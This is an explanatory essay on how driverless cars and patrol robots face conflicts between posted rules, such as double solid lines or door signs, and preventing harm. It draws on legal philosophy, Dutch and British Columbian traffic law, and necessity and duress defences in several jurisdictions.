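# Posted rules versus harm prevention: how autonomous machines in public places should handle conflicting norms

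## What is a conflict between a posted rule and preventing harm?

Driverless cars, delivery robots and patrol robots share streets, pavements and buildings with people. Their makers build them to obey local signs and laws and to avoid injuring anyone. Usually they can do both, since most traffic rules exist to prevent injury. Occasionally, though, obeying a rule risks an injury that breaking it would avoid. Suppose a load of timber slides off a truck and lands in front of a driverless car, too close for the car to stop. The opposite lane is empty, but to reach it the car would have to cross a double solid line, which drivers must not cross. The car can either stay in its lane and hit the timber, which may injure its passengers, or swerve across the line and injure nobody.

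A similar conflict can arise indoors and at walking pace. A robot patrolling an office building at night might come to a door marked "Keep closed" while someone trapped behind it is calling for help. The robot has an arm and could open the door.

### Norms, posted rules and overrides

A norm is a standard that requires an act (an obligation), forbids it (a prohibition), or allows it without requiring it (a permission). Laws and signs are written norms, while customs and moral duties are mostly unwritten. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of a shop worker who must come in each weekday, must not disclose confidential information to other companies, and may take a day off if he has requested it in advance. The permission lifts the obligation for that day. Similarly, under British Columbia's Motor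 Vehicle Act, a red light forbids drivers to proceed, but a driver who has stopped and yielded to the people and vehicles lawfully crossing may turn right unless a sign prohibits it.

A posted rule is a norm set out in advance, in words or symbols, and addressed to everyone present. Examples include a double line on a road, a sign on a door, and every article of a traffic code. The duty not to hurt people is much broader than any of these, although traffic codes contain general versions of it. British Columbia's traffic act, for example, forbids driving "without due care and attention".

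Two norms conflict when both apply to an agent and no available act satisfies both. This can happen even when their wording is compatible. Joyce's shop worker has two further duties, to answer the phone immediately when a customer calls and to serve at the cash register between ten and eleven. These conflict only if the phone rings while he is serving. The car's conflict also depends on the circumstances. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a car detects a stationary vehicle while moving too fast to stop in time and can avoid it only by changing lanes. When the same car approaches more slowly, it brakes to a halt and stays in its lane. When the stationary vehicle is double-parked and leaves enough room, the car steers round it without touching a line. The rules are the same in all three versions (the paper ranks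 them, with "no collision" at the top), but only the first forces a choice between avoiding a collision and keeping to the lane.

These machines usually respond to trouble by stopping. Engineers use the term minimal-risk condition for the state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Stopping resolves many apparent conflicts. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) discusses a car stuck behind an unloading truck, with a continuous line on one side and a sidewalk on the other. A human driver would wait a while, check the opposite lane and cross the line. The automated car can wait until the truck leaves and lose only time, so the posted rule conflicts with making progress, not with preventing harm. The car in front of the timber cannot reach a safe stop. The patrol robot can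 comply with the sign by standing still indefinitely, but the person would remain behind the door.

An override is a deliberate departure from a posted rule for the sake of a norm that the machine treats as more important. The car overrides the rule if it crosses the line on purpose to miss the timber. Drifting over the line because its camera misread the paint also breaks the rule, but it is not an override because it is not deliberate.

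### Direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts

Logicians sort norm conflicts by comparing the acts that the two norms govern. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) distinguishes three types, building on a scheme that the legal philosopher Alf Ross set out in 1958. The paper's examples come from the kitchen, but all three types also occur on streets.

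In a direct conflict, one norm requires an act that the other forbids. For example, a police officer may wave a car into a junction while the light is red. The British Columbia act requires drivers to obey signals "unless otherwise directed by a peace officer", so the officer prevails. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on combinations of traffic rules, also ranks people directing traffic above lights, followed by signs and then road markings.

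In an indirect conflict, one norm governs a special case of the act that the other governs. For example, a sign closes a street to all vehicles, but a flagger at roadworks directs cars through one block of it. Driving through that block is one way of driving in the street, so the driver cannot obey both. The British Columbia act binds drivers to a flagger's directions in one section and to traffic signs in another, and the exception in the section on signs mentions only peace officers and the people they authorise. On that wording alone, both norms can remain in force. Whether the norms conflict depends on which is broader. If a detour sign obliges drivers to leave the road at the next junction and another sign there forbids left turns, the obligation is broader than the prohibition, and a driver can satisfy both by turning right. Olson and colleagues prove that a broad obligation and a narrow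 prohibition do not conflict, because meeting the obligation does not require the forbidden version of the act.

An intersecting conflict involves two kinds of act that overlap, though neither contains the other, such as avoiding the timber and crossing the line. A car can avoid the timber by braking, without crossing the line, and it can cross the line when there is no timber. It does both when it swerves over the line to avoid the timber. Olson and colleagues argue that intersecting norms do not truly conflict. To adapt their kitchen example, someone who must cook vegetables and must not help with the cooking can obey both norms by cooking the vegetables alone.

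This is right as long as the obligation can be met in some other way, which is why the car with room to brake has no problem. The car in front of the timber can avoid it only by crossing the line, so avoiding is, for the moment, a special case of crossing. The intersecting pair has become an indirect conflict between a broad prohibition and a narrow obligation. A designer who compares only the wording of the rules will not find this conflict, because it depends on the car's speed, the distance to the timber and the grip of the tyres. The calculus is not much help in resolving it either. It gives precedence to the later norm, which suits its purpose of tracking what one person currently wants but is an odd way to decide whether a car may swerve.

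### Three things that look like a conflict

An exception is a condition, stated or implied, under which a rule does not apply, so acting against the rule's wording does not violate it. For example, British Columbia requires drivers to stop at a yellow light "unless the stop cannot be made in safety". A car that is too close to brake safely can go through on yellow without breaking the rule.

Whether the running example is a true conflict therefore depends on the jurisdiction in which the timber falls. The Hong Kong Transport Department tells drivers that they may cross double white lines to avoid an accident, which fits the case exactly. In Quebec, the ban on crossing two solid lines does not apply when the driver's way is blocked or closed, according to *Demarcation Lines*, an information sheet from the Montreal police. *Road markings* explains that the United Kingdom uses these lines to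 prevent overtaking where visibility is restricted and to separate opposing traffic on certain hills. But rule 129 of its Highway Code, reproduced in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets drivers cross if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear.

British Columbia is stricter. Section 155 of the act, as quoted by the road-safety website DriveSmartBC, requires drivers to keep to the right of a solid double line "despite anything in this Part". The section excuses drivers who are avoiding an obstruction and have first made sure that the move is safe, but in the text printed in Castanet's *Left Over Island*, this exception applies only to single lines and to double lines with a broken line on the driver's side. Drivers may also cross when they enter or leave the highway and, since recent amendments that DriveSmartBC describes, when they pass a vulnerable road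 user. None of these exceptions lets a driver cross a solid double line to avoid a heap of timber, so on the wording of the act the conflict is real, regardless of how a court might rule on a plea of necessity, the defence that breaking a law averted a greater harm.

Writers on automated driving do not always distinguish exceptions from overrides. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that records an evasive manoeuvre as both a rule violation and legally permissible under an emergency exception. But if the exception covers the manoeuvre, the car broke no rule; otherwise, it overrode the rule, and somebody has to justify that.

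Unclear wording can also look like a conflict. Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates such rules into a form that computers can process, points out that people know how to handle nuanced terms, but designers cannot assume that machines do. When a car waits forever or pulls out too soon, the rule may seem to conflict with safety, when in fact the designers have not settled what a safe gap is. *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, part of the British legislation on traffic signs, offers some guidance. It forbids vehicles to cross the line in a way likely to endanger anyone, or to make another driver change speed or course to avoid an accident. An engineer can measure the effect on other drivers. "Likely to endanger" still takes judgment, but once the designers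 have fixed a reading, the rule and the duty to avoid harm require the same behaviour.

With speed limits, an exception can remove the conflict between laws without removing the danger. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, considers a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour on which most people drive at 80. An automated car can keep to the limit or keep up with the traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. In British Columbia, driving too slowly can be an offence, but the ban exempts anyone who drives slowly "in compliance with law", and no written rule there requires the car to speed. If 65 is the more dangerous speed on that road, the posted rule still conflicts with preventing harm.

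The last case that can be mistaken for this conflict is a dilemma in which every option harms someone. In the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral philosophy, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The bystander must choose who gets hurt, and the choice need not involve a posted rule. The car in front of the timber can avoid harm by crossing the line, and the line is the only reason not to. If a motorcyclist were in the opposite lane, the case would become a dilemma, and the line would matter much less than who might be hurt.

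*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes planning a path for a test car that must collide either with a vehicle driving the wrong way in its own lane or with one in the opposite lane. If all collisions count alike, the car should swerve, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If the designers treat collisions that the car causes as worse than those that others cause, it should stay in its lane, even though the impact will be faster. Relaxing the lane rule does not settle how the designers should weigh harm against blame.

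Such dilemmas are also a poor guide to what most robots will meet. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz asked their colleagues to study more ordinary situations. In one of their examples, a robot attendant at a centre for older people enforces the rules of the common room and reports signs of distress to the staff. A resident who has been eating sugary food against medical advice asks it to stay past closing time for a confidential talk about their health. Nobody's life is in immediate danger, but the house rules, confidentiality and the resident's health all bear on what the robot should do.

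### Causing harm and failing to rescue

The timber and the closed door differ in the source of the harm. If the car obeys the line, its own momentum injures its passengers. If the patrol robot obeys the sign, it fails to rescue someone from harm caused by chance or another person. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his science fiction of the 1940s, covers both cases by forbidding a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In "Little Lost Robot", the inaction clause leads robots to destroy themselves trying to rescue workers who are in no real danger. Once engineers delete the clause, a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone and then decline to catch it.

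There are three reasons for a posted rule to yield more readily when the machine would otherwise cause the harm itself. First, the duty not to cause harm concerns only what the machine is about to do, whereas a duty to rescue extends to anyone in trouble nearby. A machine with general permission to break rules for rescues could find an occasion to do so on every round. Second, the car has better information than the robot. The car measures its speed and its distance from the timber, while the robot has to infer from a voice that somebody is in danger and may have no information about why the door should stay closed. There could be a fire on the other side. Third, nobody else can steer the car in the second before impact, but the robot can call a guard or the fire brigade. British Columbia's yellow-light exception is consistent with this distinction. It protects drivers from a danger that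 their own braking would create, but it would not help someone who runs a red light to get an injured stranger to hospital.

All of these are matters of degree, however. If the person behind the door is struggling to breathe and the nearest guard is ten minutes away, an open door matters very little by comparison, and it seems absurd for the robot to obey the sign. The boundary is also not always sharp. One could describe the swerve as rescuing the passengers from the truck driver's carelessness, though the car is carrying them towards the timber. Rescue can happen on roads too. A driverless car that comes upon someone lying in the road could stop across the lane to shield them from traffic, even where a sign prohibits stopping. This would be a rescue because the car did not put the person there and could drive round them without touching them.

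## Why do sound rules sometimes forbid the safer act?

Whoever writes a posted rule has to decide in advance what everyone should do in a whole class of situations, and can only go by what those situations are usually like. For example, the people who decide to paint a double line on a stretch of road know that a hill or bend hides oncoming traffic there, and that drivers who overtake on such stretches sometimes meet someone coming the other way. They don't know that a truck will one day lose its load at that spot while the opposite lane is empty.

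Rules are generalisations, as the legal theorist Schauer argued in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A command can tell one person what to do now, but a rule covers a class of events. One of his examples is the minimum driving age. Lawmakers want responsible drivers, and they set the age at sixteen because officials can check a date of birth far more easily than a person's character. They know the rule will exclude some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allow some irresponsible forty-year-olds to drive, but it may still be a good rule.

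### Hart's park and Fuller's truck

Much of the modern discussion starts from an example in Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, of a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought that any rule in general words has both, because people could not communicate unless a word such as "vehicle" had some standard instance, but nature and human invention keep producing things that only partly resemble it. Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so a person has to decide it and take responsibility for the decision. Hart noted that a toy car cannot declare itself a vehicle for the purpose of the rule, whereas a delivery robot has to classify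 itself before it enters the park.

Hart returned to the park example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. There he used the term "open texture" for the fact that rules become uncertain at some point, however smoothly they work in ordinary cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had earlier used the term for something like the possibility of vagueness. A word can have a sharp use for a century and then become vague when someone builds a new kind of thing, such as a robot that travels on pavements.

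A car that crosses two solid lines to avoid the timber breaks the rule on any reading, yet obeying the rule would be more dangerous. Open texture explains why a machine may not know what a rule requires, but it does not explain this conflict, because the case falls within the rule's core meaning.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply printed alongside Hart's article, attacked the idea of the core. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule covers a case without asking what the rule is for. Easy cases seem to need no such inquiry only because every plausible purpose gives the same answer. For example, a noisy car has to stay out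 whether the council wants quiet or wants to protect pedestrians.

Fuller's second example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

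Fifty years later Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, pointed out that the truck example counts against Fuller as well as for him, because it has force only if the truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. So the words carry a meaning before anyone asks about their purpose, and Fuller had found a gap between that meaning and the best result. Schauer prefers the example of the sleeping passenger, since a truck on a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, whereas a sleeping man is clearly asleep. He also mentions a case from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation in a town where the law forbids drawing blood in the streets.

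Fuller and Schauer would describe the car's swerve differently. The double line is there to prevent collisions, so on Fuller's approach the rule does not cover a car that crosses into an empty lane to avoid one, and the swerve falls under an implied exception. On Schauer's approach, the rule's words cover the swerve, and the car has overridden the rule. Designers have a practical reason to prefer Schauer's description, because it keeps the departure visible so that somebody can check whether it was justified. Purposes are also harder to establish than words. The park sign, for example, does not state its purpose. If the council wants quiet, an electric van may enter, but if it wants to protect toddlers, the electric van may be worse than a noisy one because they will not hear it coming.

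### Rules that cover too much or too little

The central theme of Schauer's 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*, according to DeCew's (1994) review of the same title, is that rules are crude, probabilistic generalisations, and people who follow them will sometimes reach poor or plainly wrong results. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases where the reason behind it is absent, and under-inclusive when it misses cases where that reason is present.

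A speed limit of 55 miles per hour whose only purpose is to prevent crashes still forbids driving at 60 on a dry, straight and empty road at noon, which endangers hardly anybody. In that case the rule is over-inclusive. It is also under-inclusive, because it allows driving at 50 in thick fog, which may be reckless. Changing the number does not help much, because a limit of 40 would forbid more of the reckless drives in fog but also more of the harmless ones in sunshine, and a limit of 70 would forbid fewer of both.

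When a speed limit is under-inclusive, the car can slow to 30 in the fog without breaking the rule. When the limit is over-inclusive, the car usually loses only time, since 55 on the empty road is no more dangerous than 60. A rule conflicts with preventing harm only when it forbids an act that is safer than every permitted one. Suppose a lorry alongside the car begins to drift into the car's lane while another vehicle follows close behind, and the car can get clear only by accelerating to 65 for a few seconds. The limit then forbids the safer act. The double line in front of the timber is over-inclusive in the same way. Such moments are rare, and a rule that works well on almost every other occasion may still be the best one available.

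Schauer also considers who may correct these faults. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign narrows the rule if it admits a well-behaved guide dog, and widens it if it turns away a bear. Schauer suggests that an official who widens a rule seems to assert more authority than one who declines to apply it, though this depends on which official mistakes one considers worse. A driverless car that widens a rule mostly restricts itself, but a patrol robot that enforces house rules on visitors is closer to the official. If it applies "No dogs" to pigs, a visitor with a pet pig has to leave.

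### Why a rule keeps its force when it misfires

An agent who sees that a rule is over-inclusive in a particular case could set it aside. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. The agent treats the rule as a rule of thumb and departs from it whenever following it would not serve its purpose. In rule-based decision-making, the agent treats the rule as entrenched, so its wording is a reason to comply even when compliance does not serve the purpose. In an intermediate approach, rule-sensitive particularism, the agent does whatever is best all things considered but counts the value of having a rule among those things. Schauer regards these approaches as points on a continuum.

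Entrenchment looks perverse, and Schauer admits that it produces wrong results. According to DeCew, he does not think fairness or predictability is enough to justify it, and relies more on an argument about error. People who are free to set rules aside will sometimes do so mistakenly, through bias, ignorance or confusion. Where those mistakes would be worse than the ones caused by following the rule, it is better to follow it. Entrenchment also makes practices harder to change and determines who has the authority to change them. DeCew expects many readers to remain unpersuaded, but she passes on a point in Schauer's favour from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. A rule creates expectations, so people may have a right to complain about a breach even when it did not undermine the rule's purpose. This matters a great deal on roads, where a driver coming over the brow of a hill relies on everyone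 else being on their own side of the line.

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Joseph Raz (1999), another legal philosopher, explained more exactly how a rule enters into an agent's reasoning. He argued that a rule gives the agent both a reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some competing considerations. For example, a driver who is late for a meeting might be stuck behind a tractor on a road where a double line forbids overtaking. If the rule were only a weighty reason, she would weigh it against her lateness, and a sufficiently important meeting would outweigh it. On Raz's account, the rule excludes her lateness as a reason to overtake, however important the meeting is.

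Exclusionary reasons bar only some competing considerations. An agent who sees that a rule gives the wrong result therefore has to ask whether the rule bars the consideration that makes the result wrong. If the double line bars only hurry and convenience, the danger from the timber still counts and easily outweighs the rule. If the line also bars the driver's own judgment about safety, she should stay in her lane even when she is right that swerving would be safer. There is a case for this second reading, because drivers who overtake on blind hills usually believe that it is safe, and a rule that let them act on that belief would stop very few of them. A sensible rule would bar the driver's judgment about whether it is safe to overtake but let her take into account an obstacle that she cannot otherwise avoid.

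Raz's exclusion concerns what an agent acts on, so the agent can still notice that the rule is giving a bad result. A programmer can build a car that does the same. On the highway where most people drive at 80 and the limit is 65, the car could keep to the limit, record that doing so seemed more dangerous, and send the record to its maker. Critics of Raz doubt that anyone should completely disregard a valid reason, and some think that exclusionary reasons are ordinary reasons under another name. In software, at least, excluding a consideration differs from outweighing it, because an outweighed consideration enters the calculation of what to do and would prevail if it were large enough, while an excluded one never enters it.

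People can be less definite than machines about the rules they follow. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* argues that rules work best when people believe they dictate what to do in every case they cover, although this belief is not quite true. Most drivers believe they must never cross a double line, yet would cross one to avoid a pile of timber. The programmer of a driverless car has to decide whether the car will cross the line in that situation.

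### Dutch traffic law as a test case

The usual difficulties of legal reasoning arise even in traffic law, which should be well suited to rules. Its drafters deal with a fairly closed and predictable world, and road users need instructions clear enough to follow at speed. The difficulties also arise in Dutch traffic law, a good example because its drafters deliberately separated general rules from exceptions and wrote down how to rank many conflicting norms. Its main texts are the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and the lower-ranking Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations of 1990.

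Some conflicts between traffic rules are easy to handle. Article 3 of the Dutch traffic regulations requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, and Article 13 makes an exception for traffic jams on motorways. Rules also conflict when a police officer orders a car to stop on a junction, since Article 14 forbids drivers to block junctions and Article 82 requires road users to follow an officer's instructions. Under Article 84, the officer's instruction takes precedence. But the drafters did not rank every pair of norms. Drivers who pull out, reverse or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can clash with the general rules of priority. The Dutch Supreme Court settled this in 2002, ruling that the duty to give way comes first.

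Vague terms are less common in traffic law than in most areas of law, but some remain. Article 43 allows drivers to use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency, and a designer has to decide whether a carsick passenger counts as one. Changes to the rules are a smaller worry, because the legislation is fairly short and legislators seldom amend it, but the signs change more often. Article 63a gives temporary signs priority over permanent ones, so a car that relies on a stored map of signs may follow one that a temporary sign has overridden. Other provisions presuppose common sense. Article 49 obliges drivers to give way to people who move with difficulty, and Article 16 forbids road users to cut across a motorised funeral procession. Most people recognise both at a glance, but a machine has to infer them from the way somebody walks or from a row of slow, dark cars.

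Article 5 is the provision of the Act that bears most directly on preventing harm. It forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. The article compensates for under-inclusive rules by covering dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids. It also compensates for over-inclusive rules. Because the Act outranks the regulations, Article 5 creates an implicit exception wherever obeying a regulation would be dangerous. This flexibility comes with vagueness, since drivers have to decide for themselves what is dangerous.

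Article 5 also bans impeding traffic, which limits how cautiously a car can drive. Police in California once stopped a Google test car that was doing 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety. In the Netherlands, the same driving would have breached Article 5.

Specialists in artificial intelligence and law distinguish three ways to build a car that complies with such a code. The first is regimentation, in which engineers design the car so that it cannot do what the law forbids, and verify this before release. This gives the firmest guarantee, but only for situations the engineers can predict, and they cannot predict many of those that arise on open roads. Verification also takes some legal reasoning, because whether a car may stop on a junction depends on which of several articles of the code prevails.

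Alternatively, the car can store the rules and reason about what they require. The written Dutch rules suit this approach well because they are few and stable, most have a clear if-then form, and formal logics can represent their exceptions and rankings. However, such a system applies only the exceptions that someone has put into it. It cannot recognise that a rule needs a new exception or work out what "danger" covers. Past court decisions are little help. To learn from them, a system would need many consistent cases decided on a known set of factors, and the Dutch decisions on accident liability are too diverse.

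The remaining approach is training, in which the car learns from many examples. It may learn patterns that are hard to write down, such as how people move when they have difficulty walking. But engineers can only test the result, so they cannot guarantee that the car will behave lawfully in situations they did not test. They also still need an explicit statement of the law to know what to test for.

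Industry and government could help all three approaches by agreeing on working standards for the vague terms. A car does not need the full legal meaning of a term to comply with it. For example, Dutch drivers may not use full beam when they follow another vehicle at a short distance, and a car can obey by dipping its lights from so far back that nobody would call the distance short. This works because dipping the lights too early has almost no downside. The car has no such cautious option with the timber, where braking in lane and swerving are both risky.

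### Would better drafting remove the problem?

British Columbia should probably copy Hong Kong, where drivers may cross double white lines to avoid an accident. Adding that one clause would settle the timber case, and better wording can deal with many other cases that somebody has already noticed. A council can state on its sign whether bicycles count as vehicles. Legislators can rank norms that are likely to conflict, as the Dutch regulations do by making the lowest speed limit prevail when several apply.

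Rules for machines could be more detailed than rules for people. A human driver has to take in a sign at a glance, so the wording must be short, and short rules leave out many exceptions. A car could store thousands of exceptions and check them all in a fraction of a second. A code written for machines could therefore forbid the safer act much less often than one written for people.

Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that nobody should want, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance. One of his reasons is that lawmakers cannot know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the road is wet and whether the next lane is empty, combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰). A computer could handle a list that long, but not a case that depended on a twenty-first circumstance nobody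 had thought to include.

His other reason is that lawmakers' aims are partly unsettled. The council that banned vehicles from the park decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but nobody had raised the question of whether quiet also mattered more than the pleasure children take in electric toy cars. A more careful drafter could not find the answer, because the council has yet to make that choice. Fixing the meaning of "vehicle" anyway would settle the question "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart puts it.

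New exceptions also contain general words that need interpreting. If drivers may cross the line "to avoid an accident", a designer will need to know whether that includes hitting a plastic crate that would only scratch the bumper, or a one-in-twenty chance of brushing a cyclist. Read literally, the exception would also let the car swerve into the path of a motorcyclist to spare its passengers a minor collision. The drafters could add that the manoeuvre must be safe, as British Columbia does for single lines. With enough additions of this kind, the rule would require drivers to cross whenever crossing is safer, which amounts to a general instruction to drive safely.

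Lawmakers sometimes set a general standard instead of a fixed rule. The law of negligence, for example, requires people to take reasonable care and leaves it to them, and later to the courts, to work out what that means in a given situation. Hart thought that such standards suit activities whose circumstances vary too much for fixed rules, and that fixed rules work better where few circumstances could change anyone's view of the act. His example is killing, whose few exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly simple to state. Driving falls somewhere between the two. Crossing the centre line is bad mainly because something might be coming, and that risk varies from minute to minute, but drivers also need to know which side of the road everybody else will use. A traffic code that replaced its fixed rules with a duty of reasonable care would lose that predictability, so it has to keep some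 rules that will occasionally forbid the safer act.

The sign on the patrol robot's door has the same limits. The building's owner could change "Keep closed" to "Keep closed except in an emergency", which would let the robot open the door for the person calling for help. But suppose the door is also keeping smoke out of a stairwell that forty people are using to leave. Both situations are emergencies, so the new wording doesn't settle whether the robot should open the door. That depends on how much danger to the people on the stairs the owner would accept to reach the caller, and the owner has probably never considered it.

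## When does the law excuse breaking a rule to prevent harm?

A driver who crosses a double line to avoid a pile of timber may still have to justify this in court. If the traffic code has no exception for it, she can plead necessity. Courts set the terms of that defence for human drivers who had seconds to decide. Governments have since written rules for driverless cars, which mostly cover decisions that someone makes before the trip or after the car has stopped.

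### Choosing the lesser evil

American lawyers usually discuss necessity using section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Under the section, conduct is justifiable if the person believes it is necessary to avoid a "harm or evil" to herself or someone else, as quoted by the textbook publisher Lumen Learning. That harm must be greater than the one the law she broke is meant to prevent. The defence fails if another provision deals with the specific situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence.

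The driver who meets the timber has a good case under this test. The head-on collisions that double lines are meant to prevent are worse than hitting timber, but the opposite lane was empty, so crossing into it carried almost no risk of one. Morawetz's encyclopedia article *Justification* describes a similar difficulty in comparing harms when a starving man steals bread. A court could weigh only his life against the baker's loss, or it could also count how excusing him would affect other people's respect for the law. Some critics conclude that the harms can't be compared, because nobody has settled which ones to count. For the double line, the wider comparison would include the risk that drivers who hear of the acquittal will overtake on a blind hill. The swerve is probably still justified, since a ruling about unavoidable obstacles gives those drivers little encouragement.

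A driver who is mistaken about the danger can also plead necessity if the mistake was reasonable. Morawetz gives the example of a man who sees two actors rehearsing the murder of Julius Caesar, takes it for a real stabbing and attacks the one playing Brutus. Carelessness weakens the defence. A driver who knows her brakes are defective and swerves into a shop window to avoid a pedestrian is still liable for reckless damage. The operator of a driverless car would be in a similar position if the car had been following the timber truck too closely.

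*Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury, not the driver, decides at trial which harm was worse. A carmaker that programs its own ranking of harms therefore cannot be sure that a court will agree with it.

Many American drivers cannot rely on section 3.02. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the states that have enacted one restrict it heavily. Hawaii, for example, requires the harm to be imminent, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*. New York also requires that the emergency arose through no fault of the person who acted, and that the harm avoided "clearly outweighs" the harm caused by ordinary standards of morality. In some places the defence exists only in court decisions.

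The same is true in Canada, including British Columbia, whose traffic act forbids the swerve. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised necessity where the danger was urgent, the person had no reasonable lawful alternative, and the harm done was proportionate to the harm avoided. The timber case seems to meet all three requirements. The words "despite anything in this Part" override only other sections of the same part of the act, so they do not rule out necessity, which is not in any of those sections. A prosecutor could argue that the legislature excused drivers who avoid obstructions on some kinds of line and left this kind out, but a British Columbia court would probably acquit a driver who had no other way to avoid serious injury.

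### Acting under pressure of danger

English courts developed their version of the defence from duress, which excuses people who commit crimes because somebody threatens them. In *R v Willer* (1986), a gang of 20 to 30 youths surrounded a driver's car in a narrow road and threatened to kill him. He escaped by driving onto the pavement and through a gap at about 10 miles per hour. Nobody had ordered him to drive there, so this was not ordinary duress, but the judges thought a jury should have considered whether the situation had forced him to.

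The name "duress of circumstances" comes from the Court of Appeal's *R v Conway* (1988). Two plain-clothes police officers approached Conway's parked car to speak to his passenger, whom a gunman had recently tried to shoot. Conway, who said he took them for assassins, drove off at speed and went through a "No Entry" sign. Although the court thought an acquittal unlikely, it quashed his conviction for reckless driving because the trial judge had not put the defence to the jury. It held that necessity excuses reckless driving only when circumstances force a driver to act as he did "to avoid death or serious bodily harm" to himself or another person.

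*Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, sets out the two questions a jury must now answer. The jury first asks whether the defendant acted because he reasonably believed, with good cause, that death or serious injury would otherwise follow. If so, it asks whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have responded in the same way. Once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

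This is narrower than the American model. Section 3.02 allows a person to break a law to save property, but the English defence requires a threat of death or serious injury. If the car reaches the timber at 15 miles per hour and risks only a crumpled bumper, the English driver has no defence for crossing the line, while a driver under the Model Penal Code may have one. An American court that accepts necessity also treats the act as justified, meaning that the driver did the right thing, whereas the English guidance treats the driver as excused because a reasonable person would have given way to the same pressure.

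The English defence lasts only as long as the danger. In the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally* (2006), a woman who had been drinking drove away from her sister's violent partner and carried on towards home after learning that the police had arrived. The court accepted that she was frightened throughout and that driving away was reasonable at first, but it ordered her conviction because the police could by then have protected her. In the National Archives' *Crown Prosecution Service v Brown*, the judge recounts an earlier case in which a man escaped an attack in a pub car park and then drove at least a mile and a half home. That earlier court could see how necessity covered part of the journey. A car that crosses the line to avoid timber would have to return to its own lane once past the timber.

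Necessity can also excuse speeding. In October 2010, a police officer recorded James Pipe driving at 106 miles per hour with an injured 14-year-old boy in the car. No5's *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (2012) reports that the boy had serious ligament damage and was screaming in pain, and that Pipe had waited more than half an hour for an ambulance before driving to the hospital. The magistrates rejected his defence because the injury did not threaten the boy's life. The High Court quashed the conviction, since serious injury can be enough, but it did not decide that driving at 106 was reasonable. According to the LCCSA's *James Pipe v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), magistrates who applied the correct test might have reached a different conclusion, and the judge saw no need for a retrial.

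Drivers have trouble pleading necessity if they also deny that they departed from normal driving. In *R v Denton* (1987), discussed in *Conway*, a man charged with reckless driving said he was escaping from pursuers but had driven carefully and taken no risks. The court replied that any necessity was "to drive, not to drive recklessly". A carmaker would face the same problem if it pleaded necessity while insisting that its car had followed the rules.

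### Exceptions in the statute book

Legislators can write an emergency exception into an offence so that drivers need not rely on a general defence. Section 34 of the United Kingdom's Road Traffic Act 1988, headed *Prohibition of driving mechanically propelled vehicles elsewhere than on roads*, makes it an offence to drive without lawful authority on footpaths, bridleways, common land, moorland or other land that is not part of a road. Under subsection (4), a court must not convict a driver who proves that he drove there to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". The *Prohibition of driving or parking on cycle tracks* contains the same exception.

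The exception is wider than duress of circumstances in one respect, because it covers fires and similar emergencies even when they don't threaten serious injury. In *Conway*, the Court of Appeal cited an earlier version as evidence that Parliament expressly provides a wider defence when it wants one. But the driver has to prove the exception, whereas the prosecution has to disprove duress, so a driver with weak evidence might do better with duress.

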